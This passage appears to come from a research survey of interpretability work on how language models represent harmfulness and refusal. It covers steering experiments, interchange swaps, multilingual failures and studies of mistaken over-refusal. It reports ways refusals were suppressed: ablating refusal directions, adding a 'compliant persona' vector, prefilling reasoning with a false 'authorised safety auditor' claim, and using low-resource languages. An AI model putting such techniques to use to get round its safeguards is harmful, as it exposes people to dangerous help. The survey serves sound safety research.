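But a low cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two directions come from different tokens. When Reblitz-Richardson took both directions from the last instruction token of GPT-OSS, their cosine was 0.977 (after rescaling each coordinate by its spread). Under the additive model, researchers who compare nearly the same groups of prompts at the same token get nearly the same a + b both times, whether they call it harmfulness or refusal. For this reason, Reblitz-Richardson treats the figure as close to a tautology. At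 tokens inside the model's written reasoning, where the two comparisons overlap less, the cosine was 0.49.

Changing how the activations are read can also change a direction substantially, even when the labels stay the same. Llorente-Saguer compared harmful with harmless prompts using both of the readings described in the first section, and the resulting directions had a cosine of only about 0.3. Some of the 84 degrees in Llama 2 could therefore reflect the change of token rather than a difference between harm and refusal.

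*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) showed that two directions can be perpendicular and still influence each other when researchers intervene on one of them. A model's layers are not linear, so adding a vector along one direction can change later layers' output along the other.

That seems to happen with harmfulness and refusal. When Zhao and colleagues steered harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refused them, as they did when the steering was along the refusal direction. This is expected if a model refuses requests because it registers them as harmful, but it also means that refusal rates can't distinguish the two directions. So Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which registering harm and refusing would lead to different replies.

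### The reply inversion task

To solve this, they asked the model about the request instead of having it carry the request out. Each prompt in the *reply inversion task* contains a user's request, the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not.

The task is useful because its answers reverse the usual link between harm and refusal. A model that represents a request as harmful tends to produce words of refusal, but in this task it has to answer "Certainly", which usually opens a helpful answer, and "No" means that the request is harmless. A vector that makes the model represent a request as harmful should therefore push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that only makes it produce words of refusal should push the answer towards "No".

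Take the request to make a cake. Without steering, the model answers "No". When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction, the answer changed to "Certainly", as if making a cake could cause harm. When they added the refusal direction, the answer generally stayed "No". Zhao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, with a request to make a bomb:

| Request | Answer without steering | Change to the activations | Answer with steering |
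|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | add the refusal direction | No |

The second row is weak evidence by itself. The model was already answering "No", so the refusal direction might have pushed towards "No" or done nothing. The last row is more informative because the same vector changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". Taken literally, the new answer means that a request to make a bomb could not cause harm. A vector that represented harm would have reinforced "Certainly", so the refusal direction has the opposite effect from the one the harm account predicts.

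The harmfulness direction produces "Certainly" here, but on ordinary instructions it makes the same models refuse. A change in the model's representation of how harmful the request is explains both results. A push towards agreeable words would produce fewer refusals on ordinary instructions, and a push towards refusal would produce "No" here.

This result also answers much of the objection about misjudged prompts. If the post-instruction token encoded whether the model judged a prompt harmful, adding the direction from that token should have made the cake seem harmful to the model and flipped its answer, but the answer generally stayed the same.

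However, the task doesn't rule out that the harmfulness direction partly encodes the typical phrasing of harmful requests. If it does, adding it would make the later layers process the request about a cake more like a harmful one, and the model might well answer "Certainly". The result shows that the model uses the direction as a sign of harm, which a probe can't show, but that sign could be crude and depend partly on wording.

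### Whether "No" counts as a refusal

Zhao and colleagues presented their results on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called jamies questioned how they measured refusal. In the first steering experiment, the "refusal rate" was the share of replies that contained stock phrases such as "Sorry". In the reply inversion task, it seemed to be the share of replies that were "No". But a model that answers "No" to a question about harm has not refused to answer it. If steering along the refusal direction mostly produced "No", jamies argued, then it had failed to produce refusals, which would count against the claim that the direction controls refusal at all.

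Zhao, the paper's first author, confirmed that the rate in the second experiment was the share of "No" answers. The prompt allows only two answers, and its purpose was to make the two directions have opposite effects. Zhao added that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the vector does, which is to make the model produce words that express refusal. The context determines which words it produces, such as an apology after an ordinary instruction or "No" after a yes-or-no question. Zhao hypothesizes that models learn during fine-tuning to refuse with such words, and that the direction carries the signal for producing them.

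In the reply, Zhao concedes part of the objection, no longer holding that the refusal direction must represent a decision to decline, only that it triggers the language of refusal. This is enough for the main argument, which requires only that the refusal direction does not make the model represent a request as harmful. It remains open whether models have any general representation of declining to answer, and Zhao agreed that this was worth studying.

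When jamies asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", Zhao expected mixed results. The steered model might ignore the question and decline, or it might still say something like "No". Repeating the experiment with neutral answers, such as A and B, would be a useful check, because "No" is both the correct answer for a cake and a natural word of refusal. The original version therefore can't show whether the direction encodes declining or negative words.

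An experiment by Reblitz-Richardson shows that a model can begin a reply as if it will comply and still not help. OLMo 3 normally refused 62 of 100 harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the activations at a single layer, a milder intervention than the one that had eliminated refusals in this model. Refusals rose to 78 instead of falling. The model refused 33 requests that it had previously answered and stopped refusing 17 others, but all 17 of those new replies began "Certainly, however" and then redirected the user. Removing any of five random directions in the same way changed no decisions, so the effect was specific to the refusal direction.

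Counting stock phrases can therefore overcount or undercount refusals, because a reply may apologise and then help, or agree and then decline. Refusal rates are a reasonable summary when steering changes most of the replies, but small differences in the rates may reflect only a change in how the replies begin.

### How well the result has held up

Zhao and colleagues claim that steering along the harmfulness direction can make models interpret harmless instructions as harmful. In the only independent attempt to repeat the reply inversion task, Reblitz-Richardson used a direction fitted to matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about managing them honestly. This should reduce the influence of typical phrasing. Steering along the direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, which supports the claim that steering can have this effect, but not that it usually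 does.

The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B was less convincing. In a first test, adding the harmfulness direction reversed 23% of the model's answers. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the test with random directions for comparison and made all the added vectors the same length. This time the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone. The Llama 3.1 result is awkward because Zhao and colleagues had reported the effect in the closely related Llama 3.

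The length of the added vector may explain some of it. An earlier attempt by Reblitz-Richardson added the plain difference in means and found no effect, which turned out to be due to the vector's size. A vector that is too short won't change the model's answer, and a very long one can push the activations into regions that no real prompt reaches, where a changed answer is weak evidence about normal processing. Random vectors of the same length help to tell these cases apart because they show how often answers change when the model is merely disturbed.

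### Separate signals with a possible causal link

Zhao and colleagues' experiments don't show that harmfulness and refusal have separate causes, though their paper's title says that models encode the two "separately". The results fit equally well with a simple chain in which the model encodes harm at the last instruction token, the harm signal produces a refusal signal at the template tokens, and the refusal signal produces the apology. In such a chain, adding harmfulness would change both the model's judgement of harm and its behaviour, while adding refusal would change only its behaviour, because refusal comes after the judgement. Zhao and colleagues observed both effects.

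The order of the tokens also suggests that recognizing harm leads to refusal. Information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a signal at the last instruction token can influence the template tokens that follow, but not the reverse. Arditi and colleagues' ablations are also consistent with this sequence, since removing a later step would stop refusals and leave the recognition of harm intact.

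The models' mistakes rule out a strict chain, though, in which refusal depends only on the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues found that every model they tested refused some requests it had placed among the harmless ones, so something else must be able to trigger a refusal. The template tokens attend directly to every word of the request, so an alarming word could trigger one even when the harmfulness signal is low. Likewise, when a model answers a request it has placed among the harmful ones, either the harmfulness signal must have no effect on the response or another signal must outweigh it.

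Adding vectors shows that the harmfulness direction can cause refusals, but it can't establish that the direction normally does so or how much each route contributes. A more direct test would be to remove the harmfulness signal from requests that a model refuses and count how many it still refuses. Another would be to replace some of a harmful request's activations with those from a matched harmless request and measure how far the refusal signal falls.

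## What the decision to refuse draws on

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models word their refusals, found that models mostly appeal to ethics and criticise the request instead of citing guidelines or their own limitations. Such a refusal might come from the same processing that lets the model judge right and wrong, or from a cruder sign of harm, with the moral language appearing only as the model writes its reply.

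Some behaviour fits the second possibility. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations to help people get round rules that didn't deserve to be obeyed, such as rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reasons against the rule but still declined to help. Replies alone can't settle the question, because a model could take a rule's injustice into account and still judge that it shouldn't help anyone break it. A better test is to change the model's activations and see whether the same changes affect both moral judgment and refusal.

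### Moral content and moral verdicts

Reblitz-Richardson ran such tests on OLMo 3 7B and made related measurements in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The first step was to locate moral content using three datasets of morally loaded and neutral texts. A typical pair would contrast a woman returning the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake with a woman counting her change. The difference in means for each dataset gave one direction, and the three directions span a three-dimensional *moral subspace*, which consists of all their combinations.

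Other studies find several related moral directions. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), directions for six kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness, had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with one another. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that intervening along such directions changes a model's moral behaviour, so they do more than track moral vocabulary.

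Reblitz-Richardson next computed a *judgment direction*, the difference between the average activation before the model approves of something and the average before it disapproves. Comparing verdicts on items with the same correct answer should make the direction track the verdict more than the content of the item. The judgment and refusal directions both come from the post-instruction token, so comparing them doesn't mix in a difference in position.

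### A narrow channel before the answer

At the post-instruction token, activations vary in surprisingly few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the *participation ratio*:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and the ratio estimates the effective number of dimensions. If ten directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have none, the ratio is 100/10, or 10. If one of the ten has a variance of 91 instead, the ratio falls to about 1.2, because that direction now accounts for 91% of the total variance.

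| Model | Effective dimensions | Cosine between refusal and judgment directions | Level that 95% of random cosines fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 14.7 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8 | – | – |

In the first three models, the request's tokens had 2.6 to 9.4 times as many effective dimensions as the last few tokens. Some narrowing is expected, because the last few tokens are the same in every prompt. Many parts of the model still contribute to the refusal signal in this *decision channel*. In OLMo 3, the most important attention head accounted for only 11.7% of the attention heads' measured effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%.

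Because this channel is narrow, random directions that follow its variation often have cosines of 0.3 or more. The low values in OLMo and Llama support only the claim that the refusal and judgment directions are not detectably aligned, since more than a quarter of random pairs in 15 equally variable dimensions would have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Reblitz-Richardson interprets these values more strongly, as active separation between refusal and judgment. Qwen's cosine of 0.32 is closer to the null level, and its value depends on how the coordinates are scaled.

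Measuring how much of the refusal direction lies in the moral subspace doesn't work here either. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, tried this kind of test on directions that were moral by construction. In OLMo's decision channel, each moral direction had a projection of 0.40 to 0.47 onto the space spanned by the others, below the 95% level of 0.557 for random directions. Because the test missed directions known to be moral, it can't show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

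### Swapping activations between matched requests

The main evidence is therefore an intervention, the *interchange experiment*, which has four steps:

1. Run the model on two matched requests, such as one for making a toxin at home and one for safely storing cleaning chemicals there, and save the activations.
2. Run the first request again, but replace the activations that feed the decision channel with those from its twin.
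3. Measure how far this moves the model's scores along the refusal and judgment directions.
4. Repeat the swap, but replace only the part of the activations that lies inside a chosen subspace.

If h is the original activation and t is its twin's, the partial swap is

h′ = h + P(t − h)

where P keeps only the component inside the subspace. Dividing the effect of the partial swap by that of the full swap gives the share of the effect that the subspace carries.

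In the first 23 pairs, a full swap changed OLMo's refusal score by −0.083. Swapping only the moral subspace changed it by −0.028, about a third as much, while swapping a random three-dimensional subspace had almost no effect (−0.0005). So something in the moral subspace influences refusal, but swapping the harmfulness direction alone had nearly the same effect (−0.026).

Reblitz-Richardson then added 19 new pairs and widened the subspace in stages by including the directions along which moral texts differed most from their neutral counterparts.

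| Directions swapped | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Swapping more directions transferred more of the effect on judgment, but the share of the effect on refusal that transferred levelled off at 22% to 27%. Swapping the harmfulness direction alone transferred 33% of the effect on refusal, which is within the margin Reblitz-Richardson set in advance for treating the two levels as equal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a sign of harm and depend little on the broader moral content that affects its judgments.

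The data support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. If the effects are additive, the 16 moral directions and the harmfulness direction together account for at most 57% of the full swap's effect on refusal, and at least 43% must come from other differences between the requests, such as topic or wording.

The moral part of the effect may not be purely about harm either. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the harmfulness direction from the three-dimensional moral subspace and swapped what was left, the refusal score still changed by −0.013, about half as much as before. That change is smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, although its confidence interval excludes zero.

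The gap between judgment and refusal is also statistically uncertain. The pre-planned comparison of the moral subspace's share of each effect found a difference of 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7 to 39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving it would take about 140 pairs. The judgment figures come from a separate set of pairs, so the choice of examples could explain some of the gap.

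Reblitz-Richardson repeated the single-layer ablation from the previous section, this time removing the judgment direction. OLMo's refusals rose from 62 to 74 out of 100, and no request switched from a refusal to an answer. Removing random directions had changed no decisions. Judgment may therefore feed into refusal in a way the swaps missed, or the ablation may have disturbed another direction close to the one that controls refusal.

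### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The result differed in Llama. Swapping the moral subspace at layer 12 produced more than 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. Swapping the harmfulness direction alone produced 59% of the effect on refusal, so refusal in Llama appears to draw on broader moral content. An ablation supports this. Editing the refusal direction out of Llama's weights lowered its accuracy on 48 moral questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. The same edit in OLMo did not reduce accuracy.

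However, part of the contrast comes from the choice of layer. By layer 16, swapping in harmless content no longer lowered Llama's refusal score, which suggests that the decision was already largely fixed, so Reblitz-Richardson compared the models at layer 12. OLMo's shares at that layer were 43% for refusal and 53% for judgment, much closer together than in the main experiment. Measuring only one layer can therefore give a misleading picture of what refusal depends on.

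The results for Qwen are inconclusive. In 19 pairs, the moral subspace accounted for 54% of the effect on refusal, and the harmfulness direction accounted for 38%. The share for judgment was 12 percentage points higher than for refusal, but the interval for this gap runs from −4 to 25, which includes zero.

No one has run an interchange test on GPT-OSS, but its reasoning can change its decision. Reblitz-Richardson wrote the opening of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. When the opening was an argument that a harmless request would assist a harmful act, the model refused in all seven cases. When it was a defence of a harmful request, such as a claim that the user was an authorised safety auditor, the model complied with six of ten requests that it would otherwise have refused, and with five of ten in a repeat. The refusal score also moved towards compliance, but scores along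 about one in five random directions moved as far, so the experiment doesn't show that the opening changed the decision through the refusal direction.

### Detecting harm without refusing it

Researchers can also separate detection from refusal by translating requests, which changes their wording but leaves their harmfulness roughly the same. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. They compared 100 harmful requests with matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

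In the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions were nearly the same in every language. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. Refusal was less consistent across languages. Kompella and Mahajan found that in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 7% of harmful requests succeeded in English, compared with an average of 28% in the Indian languages.

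Sarvam detects harm in all six languages, but the harm signal was stronger in English. A cosine doesn't show this because it ignores length. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, and English probes were about seven percentage points more accurate.

Steering suggests that the weaker signal matters. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had previously answered, and added the harmfulness direction at every token it generated. The model then refused 65% of them, and only 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random vector of the same length produced refusals about 13% of the time. Adding the direction in a single forward pass did not make refusal more likely at the output, so refusal in this model seems to build up during generation.

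The later layers may also handle the signal differently in each language. Sarvam is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. In the middle layers, five to seven of the ten subnetworks most associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language, but at the last layer at most two were.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found a similar mismatch across 23 languages. The three models they tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of online text, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. A direction fitted on ten well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in most of the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85.

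The cut-off was also lower in the less-resourced languages, so using the English one could miss harmful requests. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests often improved the cut-off. Aziz and colleagues then used 32 examples of each kind per language to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it. The refusal rate for harmful requests in these languages rose to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%.

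Recognising harm did not always lead to refusal. For 52.1% of harmful Amharic requests to Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier correctly flagged the request and the researchers added the direction, but the model still did not refuse.

These scores come from the final token of the prompt, so the direction probably mixes harmfulness with refusal. But a pure refusal signal could hardly separate harmful from harmless prompts so well in languages where the model answers most harmful requests. A probe can also partly separate the prompts by topic and phrasing, because they are translated from collections such as AdvBench and Alpaca.

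*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) offers evidence that detection itself gets worse in some languages. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova used the silhouette score, which is near 1 for distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, to measure how well the activations for harmful and harmless requests separated. The score was 0.356 in English but only 0.046 in Bashkir and 0.065 in Tajik.

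The silhouette score uses distances across all dimensions, so it can be low even when one direction separates the groups well. Ivanova's result therefore doesn't contradict the high AUROCs found by Aziz and colleagues, who also did not test Bashkir or Tajik. Ivanova measured the separation at a single layer, although the Bashkir refusal direction best matched the English one several layers later.

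### The influence of a persona

The persona a model adopts can also determine whether it refuses. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting instructions to share information fully with instructions to withhold it. Adding this direction at layer 20 cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. However, 56.2% of Llama's replies with the direction added were neither refusals nor harmful, and these were typically incoherent or off topic.

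Zhong and Li argue that the persona blocks the expression of refusal after the model has already computed it. Adding the refusal direction to Llama at layer 14, before the persona vector, left the refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised the rate to 65.5%. But the rate is based on stock phrases. With the early addition, the replies averaged 0.01 on a scale of harmful information from 0 to 3, below the unsteered model's 0.05, so the early addition had changed the replies in a way the refusal rate didn't capture.

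Zhong and Li added a persona vector at layer 20. Removing the persona direction at the same layer restored the refusal rate to 96.8%, but this only cancels the vector they had added. Removing it at layer 22 is more informative. This restored the rate to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. So two layers after the persona vector was added, the model still had most of what it needed to refuse.

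This persona's effect on refusal is less surprising given how Zhong and Li built it. Several of the "withhold" instructions told the model to refuse or lecture the user, so the direction partly contrasts compliance with refusal. But its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it did not simply cancel the refusal signal.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a related effect in a model told to act as an evil character. At first the model still refused every harmful request, but steering it along a single direction raised compliance to 95%. The same steering gave 45% compliance with the ordinary assistant persona. Persona directions don't always have this large an effect. When Reblitz-Richardson removed a direction for the assistant's tone of voice from OLMo 3, only one decision in 100 changed.

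## How many directions harmfulness and refusal occupy

Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that one direction is enough to control refusal in each model they tested, but not that it is the only one, despite the phrase "a single direction" in their paper's title. Other directions might work just as well, both for controlling refusal and for detecting harm. If there are many, a monitor or defence built around one could miss the rest.

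### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions with an optimiser instead of subtracting averages. The optimiser starts with a random vector r and adjusts it to reduce a weighted sum of three penalties:

total = ablation penalty + addition penalty + retention penalty

The ablation penalty is high if the model still refuses harmful requests when r is removed. The addition penalty is high if the model still answers harmless requests when r is added, and the retention penalty is high if removing r changes the model's answers to harmless requests. The resulting directions stopped refusals about as well as the difference in means, and they lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by about 40% less.

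The next step was to look for whole regions of such directions. A *concept cone* for refusal is the set of vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and every r in the set controls refusal. If the b's are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative, so it includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The definition excludes negative weights because subtracting a refusal direction could cancel the effect of adding another.

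Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how often ablating them made the model comply with harmful requests. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The count of five is imprecise because more of the sampled directions had little effect as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

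Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers, so a five-dimensional cone need not involve five mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter condition, *representational independence*, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, compliance kept increasing as more of these directions were ablated together, and ablating four or more increased it more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

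This is good evidence that refusal has more than one component. But Wollschläger and colleagues produced the optimiser's target replies by ablating or adding the difference in means, so the optimiser may have found several ways to reproduce the effect of that one direction. They acknowledge that using the same target replies throughout may have hidden other mechanisms.

### Refusing for different reasons

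Models also decline requests that are too vague to answer or beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts. Six involve safety, content policy or professional advice, two involve things a model can't do, two involve incomplete or unanswerable requests, and one contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each set, they calculated a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 that don't.

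In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety directions were most similar to one another, and so were the directions for incapacity and missing information.

Joad and colleagues then steered three models along each direction, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose the prompts so that each model refused exactly half of each group before steering. The table shows the percentage of each group refused after steering along five of the directions.

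| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Unsupported requests | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Treating the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control, which raises refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The table mostly supports this, but the direction for incomplete requests did almost nothing in Qwen. Many of the other figures are so close to 100% that differences between the directions could be missed.

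The directions differed more clearly in how they made the models refuse. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as human made the models respond with reminders that they aren't human, while steering along the one for incomplete requests made them respond with short expressions of confusion.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured how adding a harmful-content direction changes the wording of refusals in Gemma 2 9B. They used ten questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", which it already declined to answer. With the direction added, the model still refused more than 80% of the time, but safety-refusal words and phrases rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same length gave 1.13 to 2.16. But the word list included the phrase "I cannot provide", so some of the increase may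 come from vague deflections turning into plain refusals. When the model was given harmful requests instead, adding the direction for questions about the model had a much smaller effect on wording.

Differences in topic may exaggerate the differences between refusal directions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 groups of four similar prompts. In a typical group, one prompt would ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, which the model can't know, and another would ask for the number of a real private individual, which it shouldn't reveal. The other two would be answerable versions of these.

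Across three chat models and fine-tuned versions of them, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79, at the layer where they agreed best. Son and colleagues also report that the part of each direction shared with the other had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and the part specific to one kind had a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These figures add no new evidence, because they follow from the cosine. The shared part lies along the line halfway between the two directions, so for a cosine c its length is

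√((1 + c) / 2)

With c = 0.75, the shared part has a length of 0.94 and the specific part has a length of 0.35. Even two perpendicular directions would have a "shared" part of length 0.71.

Probes trained on safety refusals identified refusals due to lack of knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on the latter identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. A threshold shift could explain some of this gap. Son and colleagues propose that models first commit to refusing and then specify the grounds, because activations separated most sharply by type of refusal in the final layers, where the safety side was associated with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". But the directions for the two types of refusal differed even at the earlier layer where they were most similar, so the model probably starts to specify the grounds before the final layers.

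### How many directions can act as one

A simple model shows how distinct directions could have similar effects. Suppose that each category's refusal direction combines a shared vector s with a vector oᵢ of its own, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another:

uᵢ = √0.5 s + √0.5 oᵢ

Any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of Joad and colleagues' typical range. Adding one unit of any uᵢ adds 0.71 units of s, so all of them should induce refusal about equally well. The vector unique to each direction could still affect the refusal's wording.

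Ablation requires a more accurate direction. Removing uᵢ from an activation that lies along s only halves its projection onto s, which may leave enough to cause a refusal. Averaging 11 such directions mostly cancels the category-specific parts. The average has a cosine of 0.96 with s, and ablating it removes 92% of the projection.

Joad and colleagues' ablations roughly fit this model. Ablating a direction calculated from all 11 sets together stopped 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful requests, depending on the model. Ablating a direction from a single set stopped at most 14% in Gemma and 39% in Llama, but between 1% and 74% in Qwen. It is puzzling that ablating their general safety direction stopped only 2% of these refusals in Gemma, because they also write that it made refusals in the safety sets collapse.

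They also examined Gemma and Llama with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. As the simple model assumes, a small core of features was active in refusals across all the sets, and many others appeared in only one or a few.

A shared vector is a less convincing explanation for concept cones. Four perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.5 with the same vector, so adding any of them would also add some of that vector. But ablating one would remove only a quarter of the projection onto the shared vector, and many individual directions in the cones worked under ablation. Perhaps several signals feed into one later refusal signal. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction weakened another, perpendicular one in later layers, which fits this explanation, but the representationally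 independent directions don't fit it as easily.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions a researcher needs to control refusal reliably. They steered and ablated with one, two, three and five directions at a time. For refusals of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough, and adding more helped little. This is compatible with the cones, since several directions may each be sufficient alone.

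However, even five directions did not give reliable control when the prompt instructed the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Ablating them had little effect on these refusals in Llama and often made Qwen's replies incoherent. This may be partly because Wang, Miehling and colleagues found the directions using activations at the end of completed replies, and a direction that marks a finished refusal may not be the one that causes the model to start refusing.

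However, directions taken from harmful and harmless prompts also did little to stop the instructed refusals. This result is relevant to whether models have a general representation of declining to answer, which the reply inversion task left open. The shared core in Joad and colleagues' experiments covers several kinds of refusal that models learn in training, but it may not extend to refusals that only follow an instruction.

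*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that accounting for 80% of the variation in activations took substantially more perpendicular directions for mistaken refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. This suggests that ablating one direction may not fix mistaken refusals, although the difference could also arise if the prompts that triggered them were more varied.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

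In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate harmfulness probe for each of 55 categories, such as weapons, racial hate and employment scams. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca, using the same harmless prompts for every category. In the main experiments, they applied the probes to the attention-layer outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, where the probes did slightly better than in the residual stream.

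They then counted how many perpendicular directions it took to account for 95% of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors. A single direction was enough in all but one layer. If the vectors were equally long and equally far apart, every pair would have a cosine of about 0.95, so the 55 probes had found almost the same direction.

The probes may capture little about particular kinds of harm. When Shah and colleagues grouped the probes' weight vectors by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's broader categories about as well as random groups would. A weapons probe and a data-theft probe shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax" and "spokesman".

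The 55 probes could be similar because they all share the same ten harmless prompts from Alpaca. Any general difference between those prompts and the harmful ones, such as sentence form, would push every probe in the same direction. Giving each category its own matched harmless prompts would show how much of the similarity comes from harm.

Although the 55 probes agreed with one another, harmfulness can also be read from other directions. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, average accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%.

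The toy example from the first section shows how this can happen. Its harmful prompts average (5, 5) and its harmless ones (2, 1). A probe that uses only the horizontal coordinate separates all six prompts. Removing that coordinate leaves averages of (0, 5) and (0, 1), so a new probe can use the vertical one. But removing the difference in means, u = (0.6, 0.8), moves both averages to the same point, (0.8, −0.6), so no direction gives the two groups different average scores. The result of a remove-and-refit test therefore depends on which direction the researcher removes, even when both directions detect harm perfectly.

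### Two readings of the same activations

Llorente-Saguer computed two harm directions in each of four small chat models, one from the highest value of each coordinate and one from the post-instruction token, using the same prompts, template and layer for both. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, with a range of 63 to 78.

The cosine of 73 degrees is about 0.29, and its square is about 0.09. So about 9% of one direction's squared length lies along the other, and the remaining 91% is perpendicular to it.

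Each direction also worked on the other kind of reading, with an average AUROC of 0.98 for the highest-value direction and 0.94 for the post-instruction one. Directions that overlap this little can both separate harmful from harmless prompts if the two groups are far apart. Suppose the groups' averages differ by 10 units along one direction. Along a direction 73 degrees away, they differ by 2.9 units. If the scores along that second direction are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the AUROC is still about 0.98.

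Llorente-Saguer then removed the post-instruction direction from the activations and fitted a new direction for each kind of reading. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models.

| Reading | Before removal | After removal and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Post-instruction token | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Highest values, with chat template | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Highest values, without chat template | 0.98 | 0.98 |

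In a second report of the post-instruction test, the average after refitting was 0.78, so the size of the drop is uncertain. When Llorente-Saguer removed the highest-value direction and refitted on the same kind of reading, the average fell to 0.60, and results for two of the models were close to chance.

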